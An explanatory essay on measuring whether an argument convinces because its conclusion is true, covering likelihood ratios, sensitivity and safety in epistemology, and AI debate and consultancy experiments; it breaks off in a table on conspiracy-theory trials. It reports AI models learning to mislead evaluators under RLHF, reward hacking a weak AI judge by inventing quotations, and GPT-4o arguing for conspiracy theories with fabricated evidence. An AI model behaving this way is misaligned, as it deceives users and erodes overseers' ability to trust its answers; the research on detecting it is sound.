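# Counterfactual robustness tests for separating truth-tracking arguments from mere persuasion

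## When being convinced is evidence that a claim is true

A counterfactual robustness test helps find out why an argument persuaded people. They may accept an argument because its conclusion is true, or because whoever made it argues well enough to have convinced them of the opposite. These can feel the same to the listener. The difference matters most when the listener can't check the answer any other way, as when jurors hear an expert witness or people supervise an AI system that knows more than they do.

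The judge is the person or AI system that must decide whether to accept an answer, and the persuader is the person or AI system that argues for it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this setup with hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The persuaders read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and any short quotations the persuaders chose to reveal. General knowledge was almost no help with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. That starting probability is the judge's prior, and the probability the judge holds after hearing the argument is the posterior.

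Michael and colleagues compared two procedures that later experiments have also used. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so it is the false one half the time. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before the judge and can attack each other's arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The two procedures can give quite different results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs first and found that debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

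### The likelihood ratio

When a persuader convinces a judge, how much that should raise anyone's confidence in the claim depends on how often this persuader convinces this judge when the claim is true and how often when it is false.

A persuader argues for 200 claims, 100 true and 100 false, so the prior probability that a claim is true is 50%. If the judge accepts 80 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, 80 of the 100 accepted claims are true, and being convinced raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If the judge instead accepts 80 of the true claims and 75 of the false ones, 80 of the 155 accepted claims are true, and the probability rises only to about 52%. The persuader defends true claims equally well in both cases, but its greater success with false claims in the second makes the judge's conviction almost no evidence that a claim is true.

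In general, write *p* for the prior, *a* for the chance that the judge is convinced if the claim is true and *b* for the chance if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

posterior = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The same rule is simpler in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × *a*/*b*

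The fraction *a*/*b* is the likelihood ratio, and it holds everything that the bare fact of being convinced can contribute.

| Convinced if true | Convinced if false | Likelihood ratio | 50% prior becomes | 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 52% | 11% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 13% |
| 21% | 1% | 21 | 95% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 40% | 7% |

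To measure both rates, an experimenter needs a both-sides test, in which the same persuader argues for the true answer in some cases and the false answer in others. The persuader's truth advantage is its success rate when arguing for the true answer minus its success rate when arguing for the false one. The third and fourth rows of the table both have a truth advantage of 20 percentage points, but a persuader who seldom convinces anyone, and almost never of a falsehood, supplies far better evidence than one who usually succeeds either way. If true and false assignments are equally common, and rejecting one answer means choosing the other, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the truth advantage. A persuader who always succeeds therefore leaves the judge at 50% accuracy.

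A judge may come away from the persuader in the second row 95% sure, but 52% is the posterior for someone who treats the judge as an instrument with known error rates. A judge who learned those rates should adopt the 52% too, unless something in the argument can be checked independently. The rates apply to a particular combination of persuader, judge and kind of question, and changing any of these can change the ratio. The prior depends on how the persuader came to its side. A coin toss assigns a consultant's side, so the side is no evidence about the answer, whereas an ordinary AI assistant picks its own answers and, as Michael and colleagues point out, may be right more than half the time.

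### Two families of tests

The first family of tests checks whether the same methods would have won acceptance for the false answer. A both-sides test gives the result as a pair of frequencies. Philosophers have stricter versions for single beliefs, including sensitivity (if the claim were false, the judge would not believe it by the same method) and safety (a belief formed by that method could not easily have been false).

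Tests in the second family check whether a judgment holds after it has been made. The tester gives the judge a rebuttal, more information, or time to reflect and sees whether the verdict changes, or gives the same argument to a different judge and sees whether the two verdicts agree.

An argument can pass either kind of test and fail the other. A persuader who convinces people of 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones does well on the first test, but people may abandon any of those false beliefs at the first objection. They can also abandon true beliefs if the objection is dishonest enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes an AI critic trained against a deliberately weakened AI judge. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was criticising, and the judge was easily swayed.

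Suppose a historian persuades a judge that a certain courtier wrote an anonymous letter. The archive burned down long ago, so nobody can produce a rebuttal. A year later the judge still believes the claim, and a colleague who hears the same case agrees. But the historian could have made an equally good case for another courtier, so the judge's belief, though stable, is no evidence about who wrote the letter.

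The same arithmetic covers both families. Suppose that 90% of the true claims a judge accepts survive a rebuttal, and 30% of the false ones do. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which multiplies the ratio from the judge's initial acceptance. Even for the persuader with rates of 80% and 75%, the combined ratio is 3.2, so a claim that began with a 50% probability of being true and passed both stages now has a 76% probability. If false claims survived as often as true ones, the rebuttal would add no evidence. A survival test therefore also requires measuring how often false claims survive, using claims already known to be true or false.

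### Where the idea comes from

The most exact treatment comes from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) described a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a much weaker verifier of a mathematical statement. In their definition, the verifier must accept a true statement with overwhelming probability when the prover is honest, a property now called completeness. The verifier must also have only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement, whatever strategy the prover uses, which is called soundness. Completeness keeps the numerator of the likelihood ratio close to one, and soundness keeps the denominator close to zero.

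One of their examples shows how a verifier can make a false claim unlikely to convince it. The prover claims that no perfect square leaves remainder *x* when divided by a fixed number *m*. The verifier secretly picks random numbers, squares each one and tosses a coin for it. On heads, it sends the prover the square's remainder on division by *m*. On tails, it multiplies the square by *x* before taking the remainder. The prover must say how every coin landed. If the claim is true, only the heads numbers are remainders of squares, so a powerful enough prover gets every coin right. If the claim is false, the two kinds of number look identical and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing ten coins correctly is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1,024, enough to raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 91%. This works even if the prover is dishonest,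 as long as the verifier's coin tosses are random.

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* gave the informal distinction between mere persuasion and truth-tracking argument its popular name, calling them symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, rhetoric or a documentary, works equally well for whoever holds it. For example, a health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whom tobacco-funded research saved. Given equally skilled film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince equally well, whatever the facts. A symmetric weapon therefore has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it is as likely to convince people of a claim when the claim is false as when it is true. Alexander writes that with symmetric weapons alone, the best anyone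 can hope for is "to win by coincidence". Logical debate is an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of the side that is right.

Alexander claimed the asymmetry only for ideal conditions, with charitable and intelligent participants, and allowed that these conditions may never occur. The asymmetry can also favor false claims, as Davis Kingsley warned in a point recorded in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*. In the last row of the table, for example, being convinced is a reason to think the claim false. Carro and colleagues saw a hint of this in panels of judges that lacked diversity, where minority judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than those with the wrong answer corrected theirs.

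*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI through debate, in the hope that debate is an asymmetric weapon. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, and the other replies with Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge needs to assess only one point at each step, and a misleading answer loses if the opponent can find its flaw and show it to the judge.

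Complexity theory gives the conjecture some support. A judge with limited computing time who reads a single agent's proof can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. With two agents who play perfectly, the same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy, and said that whether lying is harder in any particular setting is an empirical question.

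In their own small first experiment, they trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two players who could see the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing real pixels. The classifier now sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. The comparison is not quite even, since the classifier chose among ten digits in the first case and two in the second, although the liar got to use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. So even with a fixed judge and fixed rules, the denominator of the ratio varied with the false claim being argued.

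Irving and colleagues also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. But the conjecture can fail even with an ideal judge. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) modelled a judge who starts from the correct prior and updates it without error. The debaters may only reveal true features of the world, one at a time. The true answer is sure to win if it depends on no more features than the debate has rounds, because either debater can then reveal all of them. In a shorter debate, a debater can leave the judge with the wrong answer by revealing features that are true but unrepresentative.

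### Approval as a training signal

The ratio matters in practice to AI developers because they train models on judges' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with higher predicted ratings. Michael and colleagues warned that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this process trains models merely to sound truthful. They designed consultancy as a worst-case version of that situation.

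If a model answers correctly with probability *p*, the judge approves at a rate of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *a* and *b* are the approval rates for correct and wrong answers. Training can raise this rate by producing more correct answers, clearer defences of correct answers, or more convincing defences of wrong ones. All three earn the same reward, but the third lowers the likelihood ratio *a*/*b*.

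In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after a fairly standard training recipe, people approved more of a model's answers, but the model was hardly more often correct. The evaluators had three minutes to assess answers to questions about long passages, with the passage in front of them. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%; with another, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Since no judge can accept more than 100% of correct answers, the first of those changes alone lowers the ceiling on the likelihood ratio from 2.4 to 1.5. In that condition, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. These were small models and hurried judges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But approval can become weaker evidence of correctness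 whenever it is easier to make wrong answers convincing than to correct them.

Facing an opponent changes a persuader's incentives. Judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made their consultants, who argued alone, more persuasive, but more accurate as they made their debaters more persuasive. Both kinds of expert were seeking the judge's approval. The underlying problem, according to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), is that rewarding a lone persuader for shifting the listener's belief does not distinguish honest strategies from misleading ones.

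Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. As training continued, the reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts were no longer related to which answers were right. When they also trained the model to play a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. They then repeated the training on a fifth of the problems to test how well the model's skills transferred to new ones. Skill at convincing the judge transferred more easily than skill at mathematics. Their tentative explanation is that a judge's blind spots stay much the same from one question to the next, while the mathematics has to be worked out each time.

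## Choosing the criterion: sensitivity, safety and "the same method"

Success rates measure a persuader's results over many claims. To find out whether one argument convinced a judge because its conclusion is true, a tester needs to know what the judge would have believed if the conclusion had been false. Philosophers have long studied this question while trying to define knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock at noon and correctly believes it is noon, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. The person has a good reason for the belief but is right only by luck. A judge is lucky in the same way if they accept a true claim from someone who could have convinced them of anything.

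### Tracking and safety

In his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge is belief that tracks the truth. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, lists his conditions for a person to know a claim *p*:

1. *p* is true.
2. The person believes *p*.
3. If *p* were false, the person would not believe it (sensitivity).
4. If *p* were true, the person would believe it (adherence).

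Nozick meant adherence to cover small changes in circumstances. It requires that the person would still believe *p* in nearby situations where *p* is still true, which is more than *p* being true and the person believing it in the actual situation.

Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard defended safety instead. Sosa's version requires that if the person were to believe *p*, *p* would be true. This is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two conditions aren't equivalent, because a counterfactual conditional can be true when its contrapositive is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives an example from David Lewis. It can be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have too. Pritchard's version is a little more lenient than Sosa's, requiring the belief to be true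 in all the very close situations in which the person forms it the same way, and in most of the other nearby ones.

Suppose an engineer persuades an official that a bridge can carry lorries. Sensitivity requires that if the bridge had been too weak, the engineer would not have convinced the official. Adherence requires that the official would still have accepted a strong bridge if, say, the engineer had spoken less fluently. Safety requires that in circumstances like the actual ones, such a presentation does not persuade the official that a weak bridge is strong. An official who rejects almost every bridge can do well on sensitivity and safety, but will do badly on adherence.

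### Why the method has to stay the same

Nozick noticed that sensitivity, as stated above, gives the wrong answer in a simple case. A grandmother watches her grandson running about and believes, rightly, that he is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, to spare her the worry. She would still believe he was well, so her belief is not sensitive. But surely she knows he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore added that the person must use the same method in the imagined case. Taking the family's word is a different method from looking at the boy, and if he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice.

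The family in this story are unreliable persuaders, since they would report good health either way. The grandmother still has knowledge only because she isn't relying on them. Suppose a persuader shows a judge a valid proof but would have bluffed if there had been no proof. If the judge followed the proof, the bluff belongs to a different method and doesn't count against the judge's belief. If the judge merely found the persuader convincing, the proof and the bluff work by the same method, and the belief is not sensitive.

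The test's result depends on how the tester describes the method. The grandmother's method could be "eyesight", "looking at Grandson" or, as Barrington suggests, "looking at family members at 11:20 am on a Thursday". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Clarke-Doane and Baras suspect in *Modal Security* (2019) that every serious theory of knowledge faces some version of it. For an argument put to a judge, three descriptions are especially useful.

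The narrowest description of the method is "this argument". Barrington shows the danger of describing a method too finely. If the grandmother's method is "watching Grandson zip around", then in the imagined case he is ill but still zipping around, and she can't tell the difference. No method described this finely ever yields a sensitive belief. In the same way, if the tester keeps every word and every result the same, the judge will be just as convinced when the claim is false. A more useful version keeps the argument and the judge's checks the same but lets their results vary, so an argument that gives the judge nothing to check cannot pass. For example, if the persuader cites a page, the judge may look it up and find that it doesn't support the claim.

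The method can be described more broadly as "this persuader under these instructions", which keeps the persuader and its task the same but lets its words change. If the instructions are to argue for whichever answer the persuader thinks is right, a competent and honest persuader would have argued for something else had the claim been false, so the judge's belief is sensitive even if the judge is gullible. If the instructions are to defend an assigned answer, the same persuader would have defended the false claim, and the judge would have had to detect the error without help. The same persuader can therefore pass the test under the first instructions and fail it under the second.

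The broadest description is "any argument this persuader could produce". Suppose each new argument for a false claim has an independent 10% chance of convincing the judge. A persuader who can draft fifty arguments, and can tell which of them will work, succeeds 99.5% of the time. Soundness in an interactive proof is similarly broad, because it covers every strategy the prover might use. Nobody can try every argument on a human judge. Finding one that convinces the judge of a false claim shows that the judge is vulnerable, but finding none may only mean that the search was too short.

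The right choice depends on what people will rely on later. Someone hiring an adviser should test the adviser under the instructions the adviser will actually have. Someone who suspects the adviser wants to mislead them should use the broadest description of the method they can feasibly test.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people must be able to tell their own methods apart. Nozick thought so, but Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of safety, does not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson holds that someone drinking pure water and someone drinking water with an undetectable poison in it have different bases for believing their water is pure. On this view, a judge listening to an honest persuader may be using a safe method even if a liar would have sounded identical. That may be a good account of knowledge, but it doesn't help the judge find out whether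 the speaker is honest. *Vectors of epistemic insecurity* (2020) similarly criticizes the usual conditions for neglecting people who hear many sources, some of them deceptive.

### Mathematical claims

The equation 42 × 17 = 714 could not have been false, so there is no possible case in which it is false and we can check what the judge would have believed. Sensitivity is therefore either undefined or trivially satisfied, depending on the theory of conditionals. Sosa's version of safety is trivially satisfied too, because anyone who believes the equation, for whatever reason, believes something true.

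But people can be lucky about arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The toss comes out in favor of the true equation, but it could as easily have favored the false one. Pritchard handles such cases by counting false beliefs in other propositions that the person could easily have reached by the same method. Williamson likewise counts errors about similar propositions.

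Clarke-Doane and Baras apply this idea to the case of Jan, who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. Jan learns that the machine has been stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. Each answer was correct and could not have been false. But Jan's beliefs are unsafe, because Jan could easily have entered a composite number, and the machine would have called that prime too.

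A persuader arguing for a theorem may be like the stuck computer. To find out, the tester must see whether the persuader can also get the judge to accept similar statements that are false, perhaps the same theorem with a condition missing or an inequality reversed. Clarke-Doane and Baras have no general rule for which propositions are similar enough, and Williamson seems to think that no informative rule exists, so the tester has to defend the choice case by case. A judge who catches every false claim in arithmetic may miss every false claim about infinite sets, and an average over both subjects would not show how well the judge does in either.

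### From counterfactuals to frequencies

Nobody can visit the closest possible world in which a claim is false. Sherrilyn Roush replaced Nozick's counterfactuals with conditional probabilities, which experimenters can estimate. As Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, sets it out, a person tracks *p* if

P(does not believe *p* | *p* is false) > *s*

P(believes *p* | *p* is true) > *t*

The thresholds *s* and *t* depend on how bad false acceptances and false rejections are for whoever is assessing the belief. In terms of the likelihood ratio *a*/*b*, Roush's sensitivity is 1 − *b* and adherence is *a*. A judge who accepts 80 of 100 true claims and 20 of 100 false ones scores 80% on both. If both thresholds are 95%, a judge who passes has a likelihood ratio above 19.

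Roush also thinks probability is a better guide than similarity to which cases matter. Someone looking at a tree knows it is there. The tree might have been absent because landscapers had hauled it away, or because a freak cosmic ray had vaporised it and settled in its place, looking just like a tree. The cosmic-ray world is more similar to the actual one, but it is far too improbable to worry about. Roush's conditions include every case in which the claim is false and weight each by its probability.

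This does not by itself solve the problem with mathematics, as Roush acknowledges. If a claim has no chance of being false, the probability of believing it given that it is false is undefined. Her solution concerns how beliefs fit together. Someone who knows that *q* implies *p*, for example, will rarely believe *q* without believing *p*. For testing persuaders, combining her probabilities with Pritchard's similar propositions is simpler. The tester draws a question at random from a set of similar ones and assigns the persuader an answer. The assigned answer then has a definite chance of being false, even though each individual answer is necessarily true or necessarily false. The tester can count how often the judge accepts the assigned answer.

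### A safe belief that is not sensitive

An electrician certifies the wiring in a new block of flats without looking at it, and the building supervisor believes the certificates. The wiring crew was careful, and crews like it leave dangerous wiring in only about one flat in a thousand. In a typical flat the wiring is sound and could not easily have been dangerous, so the supervisor's belief that it is sound is safe. But the belief is not sensitive, because the electrician would have certified dangerous wiring too. The certificate leaves the chance of danger unchanged at 1 in 1,000.

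The supervisor might reasonably let tenants move in, because the wiring is very probably sound, but should count the certificate as a failure. If the electrician had inspected every flat, certified all the sound ones and missed one dangerous flat in twenty, a certificate would have cut the chance of danger to about 1 in 20,000. Without inspections, the certificates will look the same even if the developer hires a careless crew, so the supervisor's beliefs are only as reliable as the crew's work.

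Roush defends the value of tracking on similar grounds in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*. Plato's Socrates observed that a true belief about which road leads to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does. Roush replies that a traveller who tracks the truth is also prepared for roadworks, or for meeting "a misleading sophist along the way". Gardiner, in *Safety's Swamp*, argues that conditions such as safety and sensitivity add no value to a belief. But sensitivity is clearly worth having for a supervisor who is choosing an inspection procedure for flats whose condition nobody knows yet, even if a tenant whose wiring is sound perhaps gains nothing from a better inspection.

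Passing Nozick's condition in one case isn't enough, though. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to give the correct reading of 38°C. In the nearest case where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, even though the thermometer would give her a false belief in other close cases. Roush's average would also include those cases.

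The supervisor also needs to be able to check the wiring without relying on the electrician. Roush describes a driver who looks at the petrol gauge, believes what it shows, notes that the gauge and the belief agree, and after many repetitions concludes that the gauge is reliable. The driver would have reached the same conclusion with a broken gauge. Measuring the petrol another way can show whether the gauge works. Likewise, asking a persuader to confirm its own earlier answers can't show that it is reliable.

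### The closure objection

The best-known objection to sensitivity is that, if it is necessary for knowledge, the closure principle can fail. According to this principle, someone who knows *p*, and knows that *p* implies *q*, can come to know *q* by deducing it. People would normally stop believing they had hands if they lost them, so that belief is sensitive. Having hands implies not being a handless brain in a vat, but the belief that one isn't such a brain is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would hold it too.

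Saul Kripke's counterexample, which *Tracking the Evidence* recounts, uses a more ordinary case. In an area full of fake barns, none of which can be red, a person can know on Nozick's theory that there is a red barn ahead without knowing that there is a barn. Wolff (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations*, notes that a person could even know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *q*, as Nozick himself had pointed out.

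A persuader could exploit the gap. Suppose a certificate convinces an official that a bridge passed its load test. If the bridge had failed, the certificate would normally have recorded the failure, so the official's belief is sensitive. If the bridge passed, it follows that no one forged a certificate to hide a failure. But if someone had, the official would have believed the forgery. So when a claim passes a sensitivity test, its consequences don't necessarily pass.

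Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure. Defenders of safety can keep it. If the official's belief that the bridge passed is safe, a forgery is not a close possibility, so the belief that there was no forgery is also safe. Roush objects that this makes knowledge too easy to get. In her theory, a person can know something by tracking it or by deducing it from something they track, but deduction counts only if they would probably give up the conclusion if they gave up the premise. An official who would have assumed there was no forgery anyway does not meet this condition.

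Roush's approach also shows how error can build up in a chain of deductions. If a person's sensitivity to the premise is 95%, and each conclusion depends on the previous one to the same degree, their sensitivity is at least 90% after one step, 86% after two and 81% after three. The same formula gives a minimum of 57% after ten. So a judge who would pass a test on each step of a long argument can still be much less reliable about its conclusion.

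*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* requires a person's reasons, rather than the belief itself, to be sensitive, meaning that those reasons would not have existed if the belief were false. The paper argues that closure then holds. For persuasion, this shifts the focus from the judge's reaction to whether the evidence in the argument would still exist if the claim were false.

### If the persuader could have argued the opposite

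Suppose a judge accepts a true claim and then learns that the persuader could have convinced them of the opposite. This might undermine the judge's belief by removing their justification for it, but it does not rebut the belief, because it is no evidence that the claim is false. Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle called modal security, which says that evidence can undermine a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. In their example, a pill unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. Someone who learns that their belief came from the pill loses their justification for it, because the pill could easily have given them the opposite belief.

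A persuader who picks sides by tossing a coin and always wins is like the pill. A judge with no other evidence should return to the probability they gave the claim beforehand. This holds even when the claim is true, because the judge can't tell that it is.

Other discoveries should worry the judge less. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who learns that a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put their brain in a vat if it hadn't landed on six, which it did. The person could easily have been wrong about having hands, but has no reason to doubt it now. Similarly, a judge might learn that an expert drew lots between reporting honestly and defending the wrong answer, and see a reliable record that the expert drew the honest report. The expert could easily have misled the judge, but evidently didn't. A judge who has checked a proof line by line also has less reason to worry that the persuader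 is good at defending falsehoods. A discovery should lower the judge's confidence in a claim only if it makes the claim less probable given everything else the judge knows.

Clarke-Doane and Baras developed modal security for a dispute about morality. Evolutionary debunkers argue that natural selection would have given people much the same moral beliefs whether or not they were true, and that learning this undermines those beliefs. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that basic moral truths, if there are any, could not have been different, and that the evolutionary story gives no reason to think people could easily have believed otherwise. It therefore gives no reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe.

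Critics have looked for equally stable beliefs that evidence still seems to undermine. In one example, a computer tells Aya which numbers are prime, and gives the same correct answers in every possible world. Aya then gets evidence that it is a random number generator. It seems she should stop trusting it, even though neither the answers nor her beliefs could have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras respond that trusting random number generators is, in general, an unsafe method, and that the example may not be coherent. But they admit that any belief counts as unsafe under some description of the person's method and, if true, as safe under another.

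Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that every version of the principle they examine is either too strong or too weak. A strong version says that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to think the belief is not both safe and sensitive. Suppose Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouches for him. Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, then tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should give up the belief, even though she has learned nothing bad about Abe. The same would apply to a judge who trusts a persuader only because of an audit and then learns that the auditor was incompetent. A weaker version says only that the evidence must remove the person's justification for thinking the belief safe and sensitive. This handles Wanda's case, but debunkers can accept it. People's justification for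 thinking their moral beliefs safe depends on those same beliefs, so anything that undermines the beliefs also removes that justification.

Korman and Locke think that, in cases like the pill, learning that nothing suitable connects a belief to the truth undermines the belief. David Faraci defends a related view in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*, roughly that a belief is true by more than coincidence only if it has the right sort of explanatory relation to the truth. For example, a judge might believe a theorem because of an argument they could not check, from a persuader who would have defended the theorem whatever its merits. The belief is safe on the narrowest reading, because the theorem could not have been false, but the theorem's truth has nothing to do with why the judge believes it. A tester can't observe this directly, but can have the persuader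 defend false statements of the same kind. If the judge accepts those just as often as true ones, the theorem's truth probably played no part in convincing them.

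## Running a both-sides persuasion trial

The consultancy experiments were both-sides tests, since a coin toss chose the consultant's side. To run such a test, the tester should:

1. Choose questions whose answers the tester knows and most judges don't, similar to the questions on which people will later rely on the persuader.
2. Ask each judge which answer they believe and how confident they are.
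3. Assign the persuader to the true or the false answer at random.
4. Use the same model, instructions, time limit and incentives on both sides.
5. Ask the judge the same questions again after the argument.
6. Check that the persuader really argued for its assigned answer.
7. Compare the true side with the false side and, if possible, compare both with judges who heard no argument.
8. Tell the judges which answers were false, and correct what they heard.

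### Starting beliefs

An early trial with GPT-3, a now outdated language model, shows why the judges' starting beliefs matter. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, they saw an AI verdict, wrong about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. Wrongly labelling a false headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrongly labelling a true headline as false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective, so readers did respond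 to some flaws.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it measured only the size of each change. Someone who initially rates a true headline 4 can move one point toward the truth but three points away from it. If participants began mostly right, deceptive explanations could move their ratings further than honest ones could, so the result doesn't show that falsehoods are inherently more persuasive.

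People's starting beliefs can also make the truth look more persuasive than it is. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-question quiz in which people earned money for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them toward either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. When the persuader was the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz takers chose its answer 88.6% of the time if it was right and 45.7% if it was wrong, an apparent truth advantage of 43 percentage points.

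But people who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. A persuader who said nothing would therefore have "succeeded" about 70% of the time on the true side and 30% on the false side, for a truth advantage of 40 points. Compared with people who worked alone, those who heard Claude argue for right answers were 12.2 points more accurate, and those who heard it argue for wrong answers were 15.1 points less accurate. People working alone gave more right answers than wrong ones, so the false arguments had more answers to change, and the larger drop doesn't show that they were stronger. On balance, Claude's arguments for right answers corrected about 41% of the errors people would have made alone, and its arguments for wrong answers reversed about 22% of the answers they would have gotten right.

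The quiz takers' agreement with Claude had a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If they had answered alone, their agreement with a randomly chosen answer would have had a ratio of 2.4, so listening to Claude argue for random sides had made their verdicts slightly worse evidence.

Liu and colleagues recommend questions that people get right about half the time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, chose theirs this way. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. In a pilot test, 90 students got 47% right. In the trials that mattered most, the persuader argued for the answer the judge had rejected, so it succeeded only if the judge switched. Some judges would have switched anyway, so Jones and colleagues used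 the judges' initial confidence to estimate how many. A judge would switch half the time if guessing and never if certain.

### Keeping the two sides equal

A persuader given the same instructions on both sides can still argue differently for each, and a tester shouldn't try to prevent this. The AI persuaders in Jones and colleagues' experiments used more mathematics when defending true answers. They made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending false answers and in 7% when defending true ones. If truth is easier to defend, differences like these may be the reason, so a tester who forced both sides to argue alike could remove the advantage the trial is meant to measure.

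A judge who gets feedback on earlier conversations may respond to the persuader's record more than to its argument. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, judges had four conversations with an AI that was always right or always wrong, and then it tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident about. If the judges had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the AI with the good record succeeded 67% of the time and the one with the bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which is not a significant difference. To separate the effect of the record from that of the argument, the tester can use only each judge's first conversation, or randomise which side the persuader argues in a later one, regardless of its record.

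Judges may also change over a long session, even without official feedback. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question while its success with right answers hardly changed, so the truth advantage grew during the quiz.

### A trial with conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of both-sides trials, with 3,996 Americans in four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 could take part. A language model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Participants typically sent the model four or five messages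 and then rated the theory again.

The first three studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In Studies 1 and 2, the instructions for the two sides differed only in the position to defend, and both allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, the model had to use accurate and truthful arguments.

| Study | Persuader | Participants | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
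|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

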